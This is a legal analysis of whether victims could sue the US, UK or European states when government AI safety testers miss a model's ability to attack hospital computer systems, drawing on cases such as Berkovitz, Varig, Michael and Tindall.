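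In April 1947 two ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City, Texas, killing more than 500 people. The government had organised the fertiliser's production for export to Allied-occupied areas after the Second World War. Victims alleged that the cabinet had started the programme carelessly, and that officials had failed to test whether the fertiliser could explode and had supervised its storage and loading badly. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court rejected the claims four to three. It ruled that the exception protected the detailed plans for a programme as well as the decision to start it, and that junior staff who followed those plans were also protected. Congress later compensated victims through a special statute.

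The U.S. Supreme Court applied the exception to a safety review in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). On 11 July 1973, a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The claimants said that the lavatory's towel bin broke a federal rule requiring bins to contain fires, and that the government had carelessly certified the design in 1958. In a companion case, a small plane caught fire and crashed in 1968 because its cabin heater was badly installed. The owner had bought the plane partly because the government had certified the heater.

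Nothing in the record suggested that a government inspector had ever looked at the bin or the heater. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required manufacturers to run the tests and prove they had met the rules, then spot-checked their work. It had fewer than 400 engineers, and one manufacturer estimated that it would submit about 300,000 drawings and 2,000 engineering reports to get a single wide-body aircraft approved. Under the official manual, inspectors were to check experienced manufacturers less closely than new ones.

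The claimants were therefore challenging both the FAA's decision to rely on spot checks and its inspectors' choice of what to check. The Court held unanimously that the exception barred both challenges. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the FAA had a duty "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it". The agency had balanced safety against limited staff and money in choosing spot checks, and its inspectors had authority to judge how far they could trust each manufacturer.

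After *Varig*, the government argued that the exception protected everything a regulator did, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument, again unanimously, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine, Orimune, in May 1979. Within a month he caught polio from it, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family alleged that one federal body had licensed the vaccine without receiving the manufacturer's safety data, and that another had released a batch that did not meet safety standards.

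Justice Marshall's opinion set out a two-part test that courts still use. The judge first asks whether the employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy specified exactly what the employee had to do, the exception does not apply. If the employee had a choice, the judge then asks whether it was the kind that involves public policy, such as how to balance safety against cost.

The *Varig* claims were barred because the aviation inspectors could choose which parts to inspect, and that choice involved policy. The *Berkovitz* claim could proceed because the law forbade the vaccine regulators to issue a licence until they received the data. The Court assumed that the family's allegations were true and considered whether the exception would still bar the claim, so it did not decide whether the regulators had been negligent. Each version of the claim has a close equivalent in AI testing.

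| Allegation about the vaccine regulators | Does the exception bar it? | Equivalent in an AI review |
|---|---|---|
| They issued a licence without the required data | No | Officials clear a model without the compulsory test results |
| They found that the vaccine failed the standards but licensed it anyway | No | Officials approve a model that scored above a binding danger limit |
| They wrongly decided that the vaccine met the standards | Only if the decision involved policy judgement | Testers run a compulsory test but misread the results |
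| They chose not to examine every batch | Yes | Testers choose to examine only some versions of a model |
| They knowingly released a bad batch although their own policy forbade it | No | A manager clears an update that failed a test, against agency policy |

The last row is the most relevant to CAISI. The regulations did not require officials to test every batch of vaccine, but the family said the agency had adopted a strict policy of doing so. No statute sets out CAISI's tests either, but a strict enough internal procedure could have the same effect.

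Claims over a failed review can succeed. In 1993 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, upheld the government's liability to people with vaccine-related polio because regulators had released vaccine that did not meet the regulations. The government has remained better protected from claims over aircraft certification. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), the same court upheld the dismissal of a complaint about an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft.

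*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) concerned officials' day-to-day decisions. Federal regulators had become closely involved in running a troubled savings and loan association, a type of bank, in Texas. They helped choose its new managers, arranged for it to hire a consultant and mediated salary disputes. The association turned out to be insolvent, and Thomas Gaubert, its former chairman and largest shareholder, sued the government for $100 million. He argued that the regulators had been managing a business, not making policy.

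The Supreme Court decided that everyday management decisions can also involve policy. When the rules give an official discretion, judges must presume that the official used it for policy reasons. They should consider whether the decision was "susceptible to policy analysis", not what the official was actually thinking. The Court set a limit with the example of an official who drives carelessly on a work trip, whose choices at the wheel have nothing to do with regulatory policy.

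### Must the policy reason be real?

Sisk (2025) argues in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* that lower courts have used that phrase from *Gaubert* to excuse ordinary carelessness. His main example is a 370-pound mountain goat that menaced hikers in Olympic National Park in Washington State. Park staff discussed the danger for four years, and the head of the wildlife branch warned in writing that someone might get hurt. In 2010 the goat gored a hiker, Robert Boardman, and stood over him while he bled to death.

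When his widow sued, park officials declared that the goat was an attraction for visitors, but the park's manual classed mountain goats as an exotic species that staff could eradicate, especially if the goats endangered the public. The courts still dismissed the claim. The appeals court reasoned that the decision to leave the goat alone did not have to be based on policy, as long as it could be analysed in policy terms.

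By Sisk's count, the government won 69 of 78 cases under this approach. That figure does not show how many claimants deserved to win, since the government may settle the strongest claims before a court rules on them. His argument from the text is more persuasive. The exception covers claims "based upon" a discretionary function, and a decision cannot be based on reasoning that nobody did. In other disputes about government action, courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, not those its lawyers thought of later.

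There is still a good case for a broad exception. Contino and Kuersten note the familiar concern that fear of lawsuits distorts officials' decisions. CAISI, with its small budget, might respond to lawsuits by testing fewer models or raising an alarm about nearly all of them. A judge who decided after an attack that CAISI should have spent two more days on hospitals would also be deciding that it should have spent two fewer days on something else, perhaps biological weapons. If courts insisted on knowing an official's real reasons, staff might have to testify about their private deliberations, although Sisk believes courts can avoid this.

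These arguments justify protecting a real decision about priorities, even a bad one. They are much weaker when a tester forgot to run an exercise, because then nobody weighed hospitals against other priorities.

A rule could separate operational mistakes from policy decisions without abolishing the discretionary function exception. *Disarming the Discretionary Function Exception* (Harvey, 2026), a paper on federal law enforcement, proposes that the government should have to prove that the exception applies, and that the exception should not protect operational staff who have no authority to make policy. A similar rule for AI testing would expose the government to claims over testers' mistakes while still protecting the managers who decide what to test. Congress or the Supreme Court would have to change the law, because the Court rejected the idea that operational decisions fall outside the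 exception in *Gaubert*.

### What *Martin* changed

The Supreme Court could have settled this argument in *Martin v. United States* (2025) but declined to. In 2017, FBI agents looking for a gang member broke into the wrong house in Atlanta and held a family at gunpoint. The leader of the raid blamed his GPS device. The family sued him and the government.

The Court ruled unanimously on two narrower points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025). It rejected a defence that the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, had based on the constitutional rule that federal law overrides state law. That defence had protected the government when its officials were furthering federal policy and otherwise complying with federal law. The Court also decided that a special provision for claims of assault and similar wrongs by law enforcement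 officers does not override the discretionary function exception. Neither point matters much to someone suing over an AI test.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote separately that the exception should protect only policy judgements, and doubted that it covered the agents' mistakes. The other justices left the question to the lower courts, which are divided. According to the Harvard Law Review's case note on *Martin v. United States*, nine federal appeals courts accept a policy reason that officials could have had, even if they did not have it. Only the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, requires that officials actually based the decision on policy.

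On 7 October 2026 a panel of the Eleventh Circuit again barred the family's claims against the government but allowed the family to pursue the agent (ABC News, 2026). The judges called their court's precedent "a mess" and urged the full court to reconsider it (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta family's landmark case against FBI revived by federal judges*). By late November the court was considering whether to do so (Constitutional Accountability Center, *Martin v. United States*). A ruling for the family would help people who sue over a botched task, but it would not bind courts in Maryland or Pennsylvania.

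The hospital family could not use the claim against the agent, because that claim rests on the constitutional right to be free from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally give people a right to government protection from private criminals.

### Relying on a published result

The act also bars claims "arising out of" misrepresentation, which could defeat claims by people who relied on what a state safety body published. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple had bought a house for $24,000 after the Federal Housing Administration inspected it and valued it at $22,750. Cracks soon appeared, and the couple said that a careful inspection would have revealed the defects and that they would not have paid so much. The Supreme Court held that this bar covers careless misstatements as well as lies. The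 couple could not avoid it by complaining about the inspection, because the inspection had harmed them only through the valuation they relied on.

In *Block v. Neal* (1983), by contrast, the Court allowed a woman to sue another federal housing agency for carelessly supervising the construction of her badly built house. Careless supervision could have harmed her even if the agency had told her nothing misleading.

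Suppose CAISI publishes a finding that a model cannot break into hospital computer systems, and a hospital postpones a security upgrade because of it. If the hospital sues for its financial losses, its claim will look much like the one in *Neustadt*. The hospital's reliance on the finding helps to establish a duty under section 324A, but it also makes the claim look like one for misrepresentation.

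The patient's family is in a better position on misrepresentation because they did not rely on anything CAISI wrote, and the Court observed in *Neustadt* that misrepresentation claims mostly concern financial or commercial interests. The appeals court in *Varig* also refused to treat a faulty certificate as a misrepresentation when the real complaint was about the inspection behind it, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision because of the discretionary function exception.

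### If the hospital exercise was optional

If the procedure allows testers to run the hospital exercise when they have time, the family's claim will probably fail. The tester had a choice, and dividing limited time among different dangers is easy to describe as a policy decision. A judge would probably compare the choice to an FAA spot check.

The tester's actual reason may not matter. The exception plainly applies if she skipped the exercise to spend longer on biological weapons, and the Fourth Circuit would probably apply it even if she forgot the exercise. Sisk quotes a 1993 decision in which that court called it "largely irrelevant" whether officials had deliberated.

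The family can sue either where the tester worked or where they live. A family living in Pennsylvania could sue there and argue, under the Third Circuit's stricter approach, that forgetting something is not a policy judgement. This is probably their best chance in the optional case, but they would still have to prove that CAISI owed the patient a duty.

### If it was mandatory

Suppose instead that the procedure requires testers to run the hospital exercise on every model before reporting no concerns. Under *Berkovitz*, the discretionary function exception would then not protect the government, provided that the procedure is binding. An instruction to "test for serious cyber risks" would leave testers too much choice for the government to lose that protection. The government would also look for any wording that allowed a manager to waive the exercise. It could not rely solely on CAISI's testing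 being voluntary, because the Coast Guard had also provided its light voluntarily.

The family would still have to prove negligence. Breaking a federal procedure does not by itself create a duty to the patient, because the act bases liability on what a private person would owe under state law. The family would need evidence such as the developer's decision to cancel its own test.

The family would also have to show that the exercise would more likely than not have prevented the death. Suppose it had an 80 per cent chance of exposing the danger. If it had done so, there was a 60 per cent chance that the developer would have fixed the model or withheld it, and if the developer had done either, a 70 per cent chance that the criminal would have failed. The chance that the exercise would have saved the patient is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the family would lose.

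If CAISI had the power to approve models and would certainly have blocked this one, the 60 per cent rises to 100 and the result to 56 per cent, which is enough. Judges seldom multiply probabilities like this, and real evidence would not supply such neat figures. But the calculation shows one way the licensing requirement helped the Berkovitz family, since the manufacturer could not legally have sold the vaccine without a licence.

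Secrecy could make a claim against the United States harder to prove. If a required test exercise were part of the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 and the NSA had skipped it, a victim's family might never see the procedure the agency broke. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of civilians killed in a military plane crash sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, and the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold its accident report on grounds of military secrecy.

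The difference between the two cases also gives officials a reason to write "may" where "must" would better protect the public. CAISI could reduce its legal risk by never committing itself to a particular test, even though its staff would be less likely to miss a test that firm rules required.

The act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so if the hospital were in Manchester, England, the claim would fail however the procedure was worded. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to every injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake that caused it was made in the United States.

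## Can victims sue in the United Kingdom over a failed review?

If the criminal attacks a hospital in Manchester and AISI also examined the model, the patient's family can sue in England. The UK has no equivalent of the discretionary function exception to block the claim. The family would probably still lose, because English law seldom holds anyone liable for failing to prevent harm caused by someone else. They would have a better chance if they could show that AISI left the patient in more danger than if it had never examined the model.

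### The Crown Proceedings Act 1947

Until 1947 nobody could sue the Crown, meaning central government, in tort. A department would often nominate an employee as the defendant and pay the damages itself, but it could refuse. Victims no longer need the department's cooperation, because section 2 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for torts by its employees and agents as if it were a private adult. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the family would sue that department.

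The Crown is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee would have been personally liable. The family must therefore show that the tester who skipped the hospital exercise owed the patient a duty of care. A British department would argue that there was no such duty, whereas the American government would rely on its exception. Either argument can end a case before trial.

### Why a missed danger is usually not enough

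The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015). At 2.29 a.m. on 5 August 2009, Joanna Michael called 999 and said that her former boyfriend had bitten her ear and would be back any minute to hit her. The recording suggests she also said that he had threatened to kill her, but the call handler said she had not heard this. The handler passed the call to a neighbouring police force, which gave its officers 60 minutes to respond, although the nearest station was five or six minutes away. The officers arrived at 2.51, after a second call, and found that her former boyfriend had stabbed her to death.

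The Court held by five votes to two that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence. Lord Toulson, for the majority, explained that the common law does not generally impose liability for omissions, and that the same rule applies to public bodies and private people. He wrote that if a system for protecting the public through licensing or inspection fails, it does not follow that taxpayers should compensate victims of a third party "for whose behaviour the state is not responsible". His examples included firearms licences, financial regulation and factory inspections, and AI testing would fit easily among them.

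The two dissenting judges thought this rule unsuitable for a force whose job is to protect people. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Lord Kerr would have imposed a duty where the police had a close enough connection with the victim, knew that serious harm was likely without urgent action, could reasonably be expected to protect her and could do so without unnecessary danger to themselves. Even this test would not clearly help the hospital family, because nobody had told AISI that a particular hospital or patient was about to come to harm.

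In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court made the rule more precise. Early on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and rolled his car into a ditch. He waved at passing traffic to warn other drivers, then called the police. The officers who came knew about the ice. They put up a "police slow" sign and swept the road, then left at 5.26, taking the sign with them. About 20 minutes later, another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both drivers.

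The Court called the officers' failure a "serious dereliction of their public duty", but it dismissed the claim by Tindall's widow without a trial. It held that a judge deciding whether a defendant made matters worse must compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had done nothing. It drew this comparison partly from a wartime case in which a public board took 178 days to close a breach in a sea wall that competent workers could have closed in 14. The board was not liable for the extra months of flooding, because the land would have stayed under water if the board had done nothing.

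The same comparison defeats the ordinary claim over a failed AI review. If AISI had never tested the model, the developer would still have released it and the criminal could still have used it. Like the board's slow repair, a careless test that changes nothing leaves the victim no worse off than if the public body had done nothing.

### Making matters worse

The result changes if AISI's work adds to the danger. In a fire brigade case that the Court discussed in *Tindall*, firefighters turned off a building's sprinklers, and the fire spread and destroyed the building. The fire authority had to pay, although it would have owed nothing if its crew had never arrived.

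AISI could do something similar by recommending a bad fix. If its testers persuaded a developer to replace a safeguard that blocks attacks on hospitals with one that does not, and the criminal got through the gap, AISI would have made the patient worse off. The UK Supreme Court told judges to look at the defendant's activity as a whole, which weakens the reply the department might make, that the new safeguard merely left something out. A driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake has left something out too, but the accident would not have happened without the driving.

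False reassurance can also make matters worse. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give misleading information that might foreseeably cause physical injury.

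AISI could face a claim on this ground if it told a hospital that a model could not breach the hospital's defences, and the hospital delayed a repair as a result. A general public statement that tests raised no concerns would be much weaker evidence, given AISI's disclaimers. UK law on this point is more favourable to victims than the American bar on misrepresentation claims, at least where the injury is physical.

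Harm that escapes from one of AISI's own experiments would also fall under this heading, but it raises enough separate problems to need its own discussion later.

### Stopping others from helping

A public body can also make matters worse by displacing someone who would have helped. The widow in *Tindall* argued that Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if the police had not come. The Court accepted that this could create a duty, and it assumed for the purposes of the appeal that the police had displaced him. Her claim failed because the officers saw Kendall as a victim and neither knew nor had reason to know that he had been warning anyone.

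This principle gives the hospital family their best argument over a skipped exercise. As in the American example, the developer might have cancelled its own hospital test because the government was planning one. If AISI knows about the cancellation, forgets to run the exercise and reports no concerns, the patient has lost a protection that she would have had without AISI. An email in which the developer told AISI "we're dropping ours, since you're doing it" could decide the case.

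AISI's disclaimers can help the department even though the patient did not agree to them. In them, AISI tells developers that it is only a secondary check, which makes it less foreseeable that a developer will cancel its own tests. The disclaimers would do little to help the department once AISI knew that the developer had done so.

The people AISI dissuades from acting could include other officials. In a 1997 case, *OLL v Secretary of State for Transport*, a judge threw out a claim that the coastguard had sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area while children in canoes were in trouble at sea. In *Tindall*, the Supreme Court held that he was wrong, because the navy was a separate rescuer. The coastguard and the navy both belonged to central government, so AISI might similarly be liable for wrongly persuading the NCSC not to warn hospitals.

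Proving causation could be easier on this route. In the fire brigade cases, the Court of Appeal decided that a public body which made matters worse had to prove that the damage would have happened anyway. This helps a family if nobody can reconstruct what the cancelled test would have found. But if the evidence showed, as in the American example above, that a proper test had a 34 per cent chance of saving the patient, the department could show that she would probably have died anyway.

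### Assuming responsibility

Someone who promises, in words or by conduct, to protect another person can take on a duty that the law would not otherwise impose. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance service repeatedly assured callers that an ambulance was on its way to a woman with asthma. The ambulance came too late to prevent brain damage, and the court held the service liable. In *Michael*, by contrast, the call handler promised only to pass the message on.

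A public body does not assume responsibility for protecting people merely by doing its job. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), a council had housed two boys, one of them severely disabled, next to a family that abused them. The Supreme Court held that the council owed the boys no duty to protect them by moving them, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court gives new guidance on liability of local authorities* (2019). The court accepted that a council could assume responsibility while carrying out statutory functions. But the boys and their mother could not be expected to rely on the council's investigation and monitoring of their situation as a service to them, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *Protecting children from harm* (2019).

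AISI's testing looks like that kind of monitoring. AISI has even less contact with the patient than the council had with the boys, and the *Tindall* judges could not see how the police could have assumed responsibility to a driver they had never communicated with. Narayan's October speech does not show that AISI assumed responsibility to the patient, because he was addressing the whole public and promised nothing to any one person.

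The position would be different if AISI agreed to test a particular hospital's network against a new model, because the hospital would act on the result. AISI could use a disclaimer to limit the service, for instance to testing only one version of the model, but it could not simply disclaim responsibility for doing the agreed work badly. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which covers government departments, a notice cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence.

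### Controlling the source of danger

Courts may also impose a duty on someone who controls the person doing the harm. In the classic example, *Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven young offenders damaged a yacht after escaping at night from prison officers on an island in Poole Harbour. The Home Office owed the yacht's owner a duty because the boys were in its custody.

AISI has no comparable control over a criminal or over a model running on a company's computers. A power to block releases would not necessarily change this. In *Tindall*, the widow's lawyers did not argue that an unused power of control could create a duty, and the Court thought they were right not to.

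The question is harder if the government has taken a model off the market, as the United States did with Fable 5 for a few weeks, and then carelessly lets it return, because officials controlled the danger during the ban. But in *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a council that had painted "SLOW" on a road before a dangerous crest had no duty to repaint the word when it wore away, because the road was then only as dangerous as it had been before the word was painted. A court would probably treat the end of a ban the same way, unless officials had given a false assurance or led the developer to drop a safeguard.

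The academics Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel have suggested that the police's special status should create a duty to people at particular risk. The Court rejected that argument in *Tindall* because it could not be reconciled with *Michael*, so AISI's status as the government's testing body would not create a duty either.

### Supervisors of private firms

The closest British precedents to AI regulation concern banks. Between August and December 1982, four people in Hong Kong put money into a finance company that a government commissioner had registered. The company collapsed the following February. The four sued, alleging that the commissioner knew, or should have known, that its managers were running it fraudulently. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth territories, dismissed the claim in *Yuen Kun Yeu v Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1987).

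A case note, *Reassertion of the Old Approach to Duty in Negligence* (1987), sets out the judges' reasoning at length. The commissioner could close a company or let it continue, but he could not manage it from day to day. Deciding whether to close a company could be delicate, because a struggling one might recover. Depositors could not reasonably treat registration as a guarantee that a company was sound. The judges also saw "much force" in the argument that fear of lawsuits would make regulators defensive, though they did not base their decision on it. They thought the legislature should create such liability if it was desirable.

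Three years later the Privy Council reached the same result in *Davis v Radcliffe*, a claim by people who had lost money in a failed bank on the Isle of Man. Lord Goff reasoned that the officials had to supervise banks in the interests of the public as a whole. Withdrawing a licence could protect future depositors but also hurt the bank's existing customers and the island's financial industry.

Some of these reasons apply at least as strongly to AI. AISI has less control over developers than the Hong Kong commissioner had over finance companies, because it cannot close a company. A decision to hold back a powerful model can also be delicate, because hospitals may need the model to find their own security weaknesses before criminals do. The people a hacking model could harm are an even larger and less definite group than future depositors.

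Other reasons apply only to financial loss. Courts are wary of claims for purely financial loss because one mistake can cause an almost unlimited amount of it, whereas negligence law has always protected people more against physical injury. A depositor can also choose a safer bank or spread the money among several, but a hospital patient has no say in which AI models are on the market, so it makes little sense to tell her that she should not have relied on a regulator.

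But the family would need to show more than physical injury to win. The claimants in *Michael*, *Tindall* and *Gorringe* all sued over death or serious injury and lost.

The fear that liability would make regulators defensive is also not a strong reason to reject it in either setting. Lord Toulson conceded in *Michael* that criticisms of this argument had force, but he thought it equally speculative that liability would improve policing. The UK Supreme Court could be sure only that compensation and legal fees would have to come from the police budget or from taxpayers. This cost is a real objection to making a small testing body liable, although Parliament could meet it by paying compensation from a separate fund.

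### If testing becomes compulsory

The inspection clause that the government tabled in October 2026 would make a missed danger harder to excuse politically, but it would not by itself give victims a claim. In *Gorringe*, Lord Hoffmann found it difficult to imagine a duty of care based simply on a public body's failure to provide a benefit that statute required. Even if a law ordered AISI to test every model for attacks on hospitals, the family would probably get no compensation unless Parliament also gave them a right to sue. In American law after *Berkovitz*, by contrast, a mandatory procedure can remove the government's main defence.

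Formal approval would make the question harder, because it would no longer be obvious what "doing nothing" means. If a model could not go on sale without AISI's permission and AISI did nothing, the model would never reach the public, so the criminal could not use it. The family could therefore argue that a careless approval made matters worse. The department would reply that the right comparison is with having no approval system, in which case the developer would have released the model anyway.

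*Yuen Kun Yeu* supports the department, since the depositors there also complained that the commissioner should never have registered the company. But they had lost only money. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1990), the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that a council that had approved defective building plans owed no duty to a homeowner who lost money. It left open whether the council would have been liable for an injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a private inspector who certified a light aircraft as airworthy owed a duty to an injured passenger. A family injured by a carelessly approved AI model would therefore have a serious argument. They do not have that argument while AISI's testing is voluntary and the developer alone decides on release.

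### How Canada differs

Canadian courts start from a similar position on financial regulators. In *Cooper v Hobart* (2001), an investor sued British Columbia's registrar of mortgage brokers for being too slow to suspend a broker who was allegedly misusing clients' money. More than 3,000 people had invested with the broker. The Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that the registrar's duties were to the public as a whole. It added that it would have rejected a duty on policy grounds in any case, because liability could have been unlimited and taxpayers would have become the insurers of private investments.

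Canadian courts have been more open to claims by people who suffered physical harm. In the 1990s a woman won damages from the Toronto police, who had failed to warn women in her neighbourhood about a serial rapist. The UK Supreme Court considered that case in *Michael* and did not follow it.

*Taylor v Canada* (2012) is closer to product testing. Kathryn Taylor said her jaw implants had seriously injured her. She sued the federal government, alleging that its health regulator had wrongly represented the implants as safe to sell and had failed to correct this after learning of the danger. The Ontario Court of Appeal refused to strike out her claim. It ruled that a regulator's own statements and conduct could bring it close enough to patients to create a duty of care, even if the statute alone did not. The court decided only that the case could continue, and did not find that the regulator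 had been negligent.

Similar claims about breast implants had failed in the same court in 2008. Taylor's claim was stronger because she alleged specific false statements as well as poor regulation. An English judge might also allow a claim about such statements under *Darnley*, so the two countries differ more over a regulator's failure to warn than over its false reassurances. If AISI learned that criminals were using a model against a small group of hospitals and warned none of them, the hospitals' patients would have a better argument in a Canadian court than in an English one.

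### Misfeasance and the collapse of BCCI

Only public officials can commit the tort of misfeasance in public office. It avoids the problems with duties of care, but the claimant must prove something much worse than carelessness. The claimant must show that the official either used public power in order to injure someone, or acted unlawfully, knowing that the act was unlawful and would probably harm the claimant or people like them. Recklessness is enough if the official saw those risks and did not care. An official who honestly failed to notice them is not liable, however obvious they were.

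Depositors tried to use this tort after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991 amid a huge fraud. The Bank of England had licensed and supervised BCCI in Britain. Legislation protected the Bank from claims for damages unless it had acted in bad faith, so about 6,000 depositors accused its officials of misfeasance. The House of Lords set out the mental elements described above in *Three Rivers v Bank of England* in 2000. A year later it voted three to two to let the claim go to trial. Lord Steyn said it was indisputable that the Bank had known from April 1990 that BCCI was in imminent danger of collapse.

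Officials could know of the danger without acting dishonestly. The trial began in January 2004, and the opening speeches alone took more than a year. BCCI's liquidators abandoned the case in November 2005, after 256 days in court. They had proved no wrongdoing by any official and had to pay the Bank's legal costs of about £73 million.

A tester who forgets an exercise has plainly not committed misfeasance. A manager might have if the developer offered her a job and she therefore removed a dangerous result from a report that the law required her to complete, knowing that hospitals would probably suffer. While testing remains voluntary, it is harder to identify a law that such a manager has broken. The BCCI case should discourage anyone from bringing this claim without an email or a witness to show what the official was thinking.

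### An immunity that Parliament could copy

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has a statutory immunity much like the Bank of England's. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, neither the FCA nor its staff are liable in damages for anything they do, or fail to do, in carrying out its functions. The exceptions are acts in bad faith and breaches of the Human Rights Act 1998.

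Parliament could give the same protection to an AI regulator, and ministers might favour this so that officials could block a valuable model without fearing a lawsuit from its developer. The immunity would make little difference to claims over missed dangers, since most of those fail already. It would mainly affect people with stronger claims, such as the patient who died because AISI recommended a worse safeguard or knowingly let a developer cancel a vital test. An immunity limited to the regulator's decisions to allow, delay or block a release would protect its independence and do less harm to people whom its staff had carelessly put in danger.

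The exception for bad faith would allow misfeasance claims. The human rights exception could matter more to a bereaved family, because they would not have to prove dishonesty. In *Michael*, the Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim but unanimously let a claim based on the right to life go to trial.

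## Do European and Japanese law hold the state to more?

In principle, both do. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges governments to protect people from deadly dangers that companies and criminals create, and Japanese courts have made the state pay for regulating asbestos too late. EU law offers claimants less than the powers of the European AI Office might suggest. In Japan, evacuees who sued the state over the Fukushima nuclear accident lost because the judges thought that better regulation would probably not have prevented it.

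### The duty to protect life

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every EU member. Article 2 protects the right to life, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets as a duty to take reasonable steps to keep people alive, as well as a ban on killing them.

The leading case on dangerous activities concerned a rubbish tip in the Ümraniye district of Istanbul. In May 1991 court-appointed experts reported that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion of the methane given off by rotting refuse, and that people were living about 50 metres away. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the local authorities to fix the problems. Istanbul City Council resisted, and later opposed a district mayor's attempt to close the tip. The methane exploded on 28 April 1993. Refuse buried about ten slum houses and killed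 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that officials at several levels "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to people living near a rubbish tip, and therefore had to take whatever practical steps were necessary to protect those people. The judges accepted that governments need wide discretion to set priorities and that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. But Turkey's own regulations already required a system for releasing the tip's gas, and installing one would not have taken an excessive share of public money.

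Turkey also violated the Convention in how it responded to the deaths. A Turkish criminal court gave two mayors suspended fines of about €9.70 each for neglecting their duties, but did not address their responsibility for the deaths. Öneryıldız waited almost five years for a court to award him compensation, which the authorities never paid. The Strasbourg judges required governments to investigate such deaths on their own initiative, because officials are often the only people who know enough to explain them. Such an investigation would help the hospital family, who have no other easy way to see AISI's test records.

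Public authorities had set up the Istanbul tip themselves, which made their responsibility easier to establish. In Norway, private companies created the danger. Divers in the early years of North Sea oil exploration risked decompression sickness, which can occur when pressure drops too quickly. Diving companies used decompression tables to decide how fast to return divers to normal pressure, and faster tables saved money. Many divers later developed serious health problems.

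In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that Norway had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life, by not ensuring that the divers received essential information about the tables. If it had, it might have ended companies' use of rapid tables for commercial advantage sooner. The court did not find that Norway had broken its duty to protect the divers' lives.

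Each diver received €8,000, and the Norwegian Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion decided that others in a similar position might also qualify for compensation, according to its *Redress for former divers and survivors following ruling by the European Court* (2014). One of the divers, quoted in the Council of Europe's *Vilnes and others v. Norway*, described the judgment as a stepping stone in negotiations that brought several hundred divers compensation and an apology from parliament.

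If AISI's testers learned that a model could break into hospital networks and kept quiet to protect the developer's business, the government would be in much the same position as Norway in *Vilnes*. A public warning like the one the NCSC issued in December 2026 would help the government defend itself.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Recent judgments have made it harder for governments to excuse themselves by blaming criminals or citing scientific uncertainty. For decades, organised crime groups, businesses and individuals illegally dumped and burned hazardous waste in the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), an area of southern Italy where about 2.9 million people live. Italy argued that nobody had proved the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness.

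The European Court of Human Rights, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), did not require that proof. The risk to life was "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable", and officials had known about it for many years. They therefore had to investigate it, act against the dumping and tell residents about the danger, even though the exact effects on each person's health were uncertain. Italy could choose its methods but had acted far too slowly. The judges gave it two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform. They postponed their decision on compensation.

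Other judgments have followed the same lines:

- In *L.F. and Others v. Italy*, decided in May 2025, the Court found that Italy had violated Article 8 by its prolonged passivity over industrial pollution near Salerno. Radina (2025), in *Italy and the Sidelining of Article 2 in Environmental Cases*, criticises the judges for declining to consider the right to life as well.
- In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, also from 2025, the Court held that a state must assess the effects of a potentially dangerous activity, using the best available science, before authorising it. Norway's remaining approval stage satisfied that standard, according to Columbia Law School.
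- In July 2026 the Court held Ukraine responsible for the death of a ten-year-old boy whom a train hit at an unofficial crossing. Officials had not dealt with its known dangers, as Matrix Chambers' *Ukraine Found to Have Breached Right to Life in Zayets v Ukraine* reports.

The duty to assess an activity before authorising it could apply directly to the formal approval of AI models. A government that approved a model without competent tests might violate the Convention even if it had no specific warning.

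### Would the Convention help the hospital family?

The European Court of Human Rights has not yet decided whether releasing a powerful AI model is a dangerous activity of this kind. None of the rulings from mid-2021 to November 2026 in *Article 2*, the court's own selection of right-to-life cases, concerns AI.

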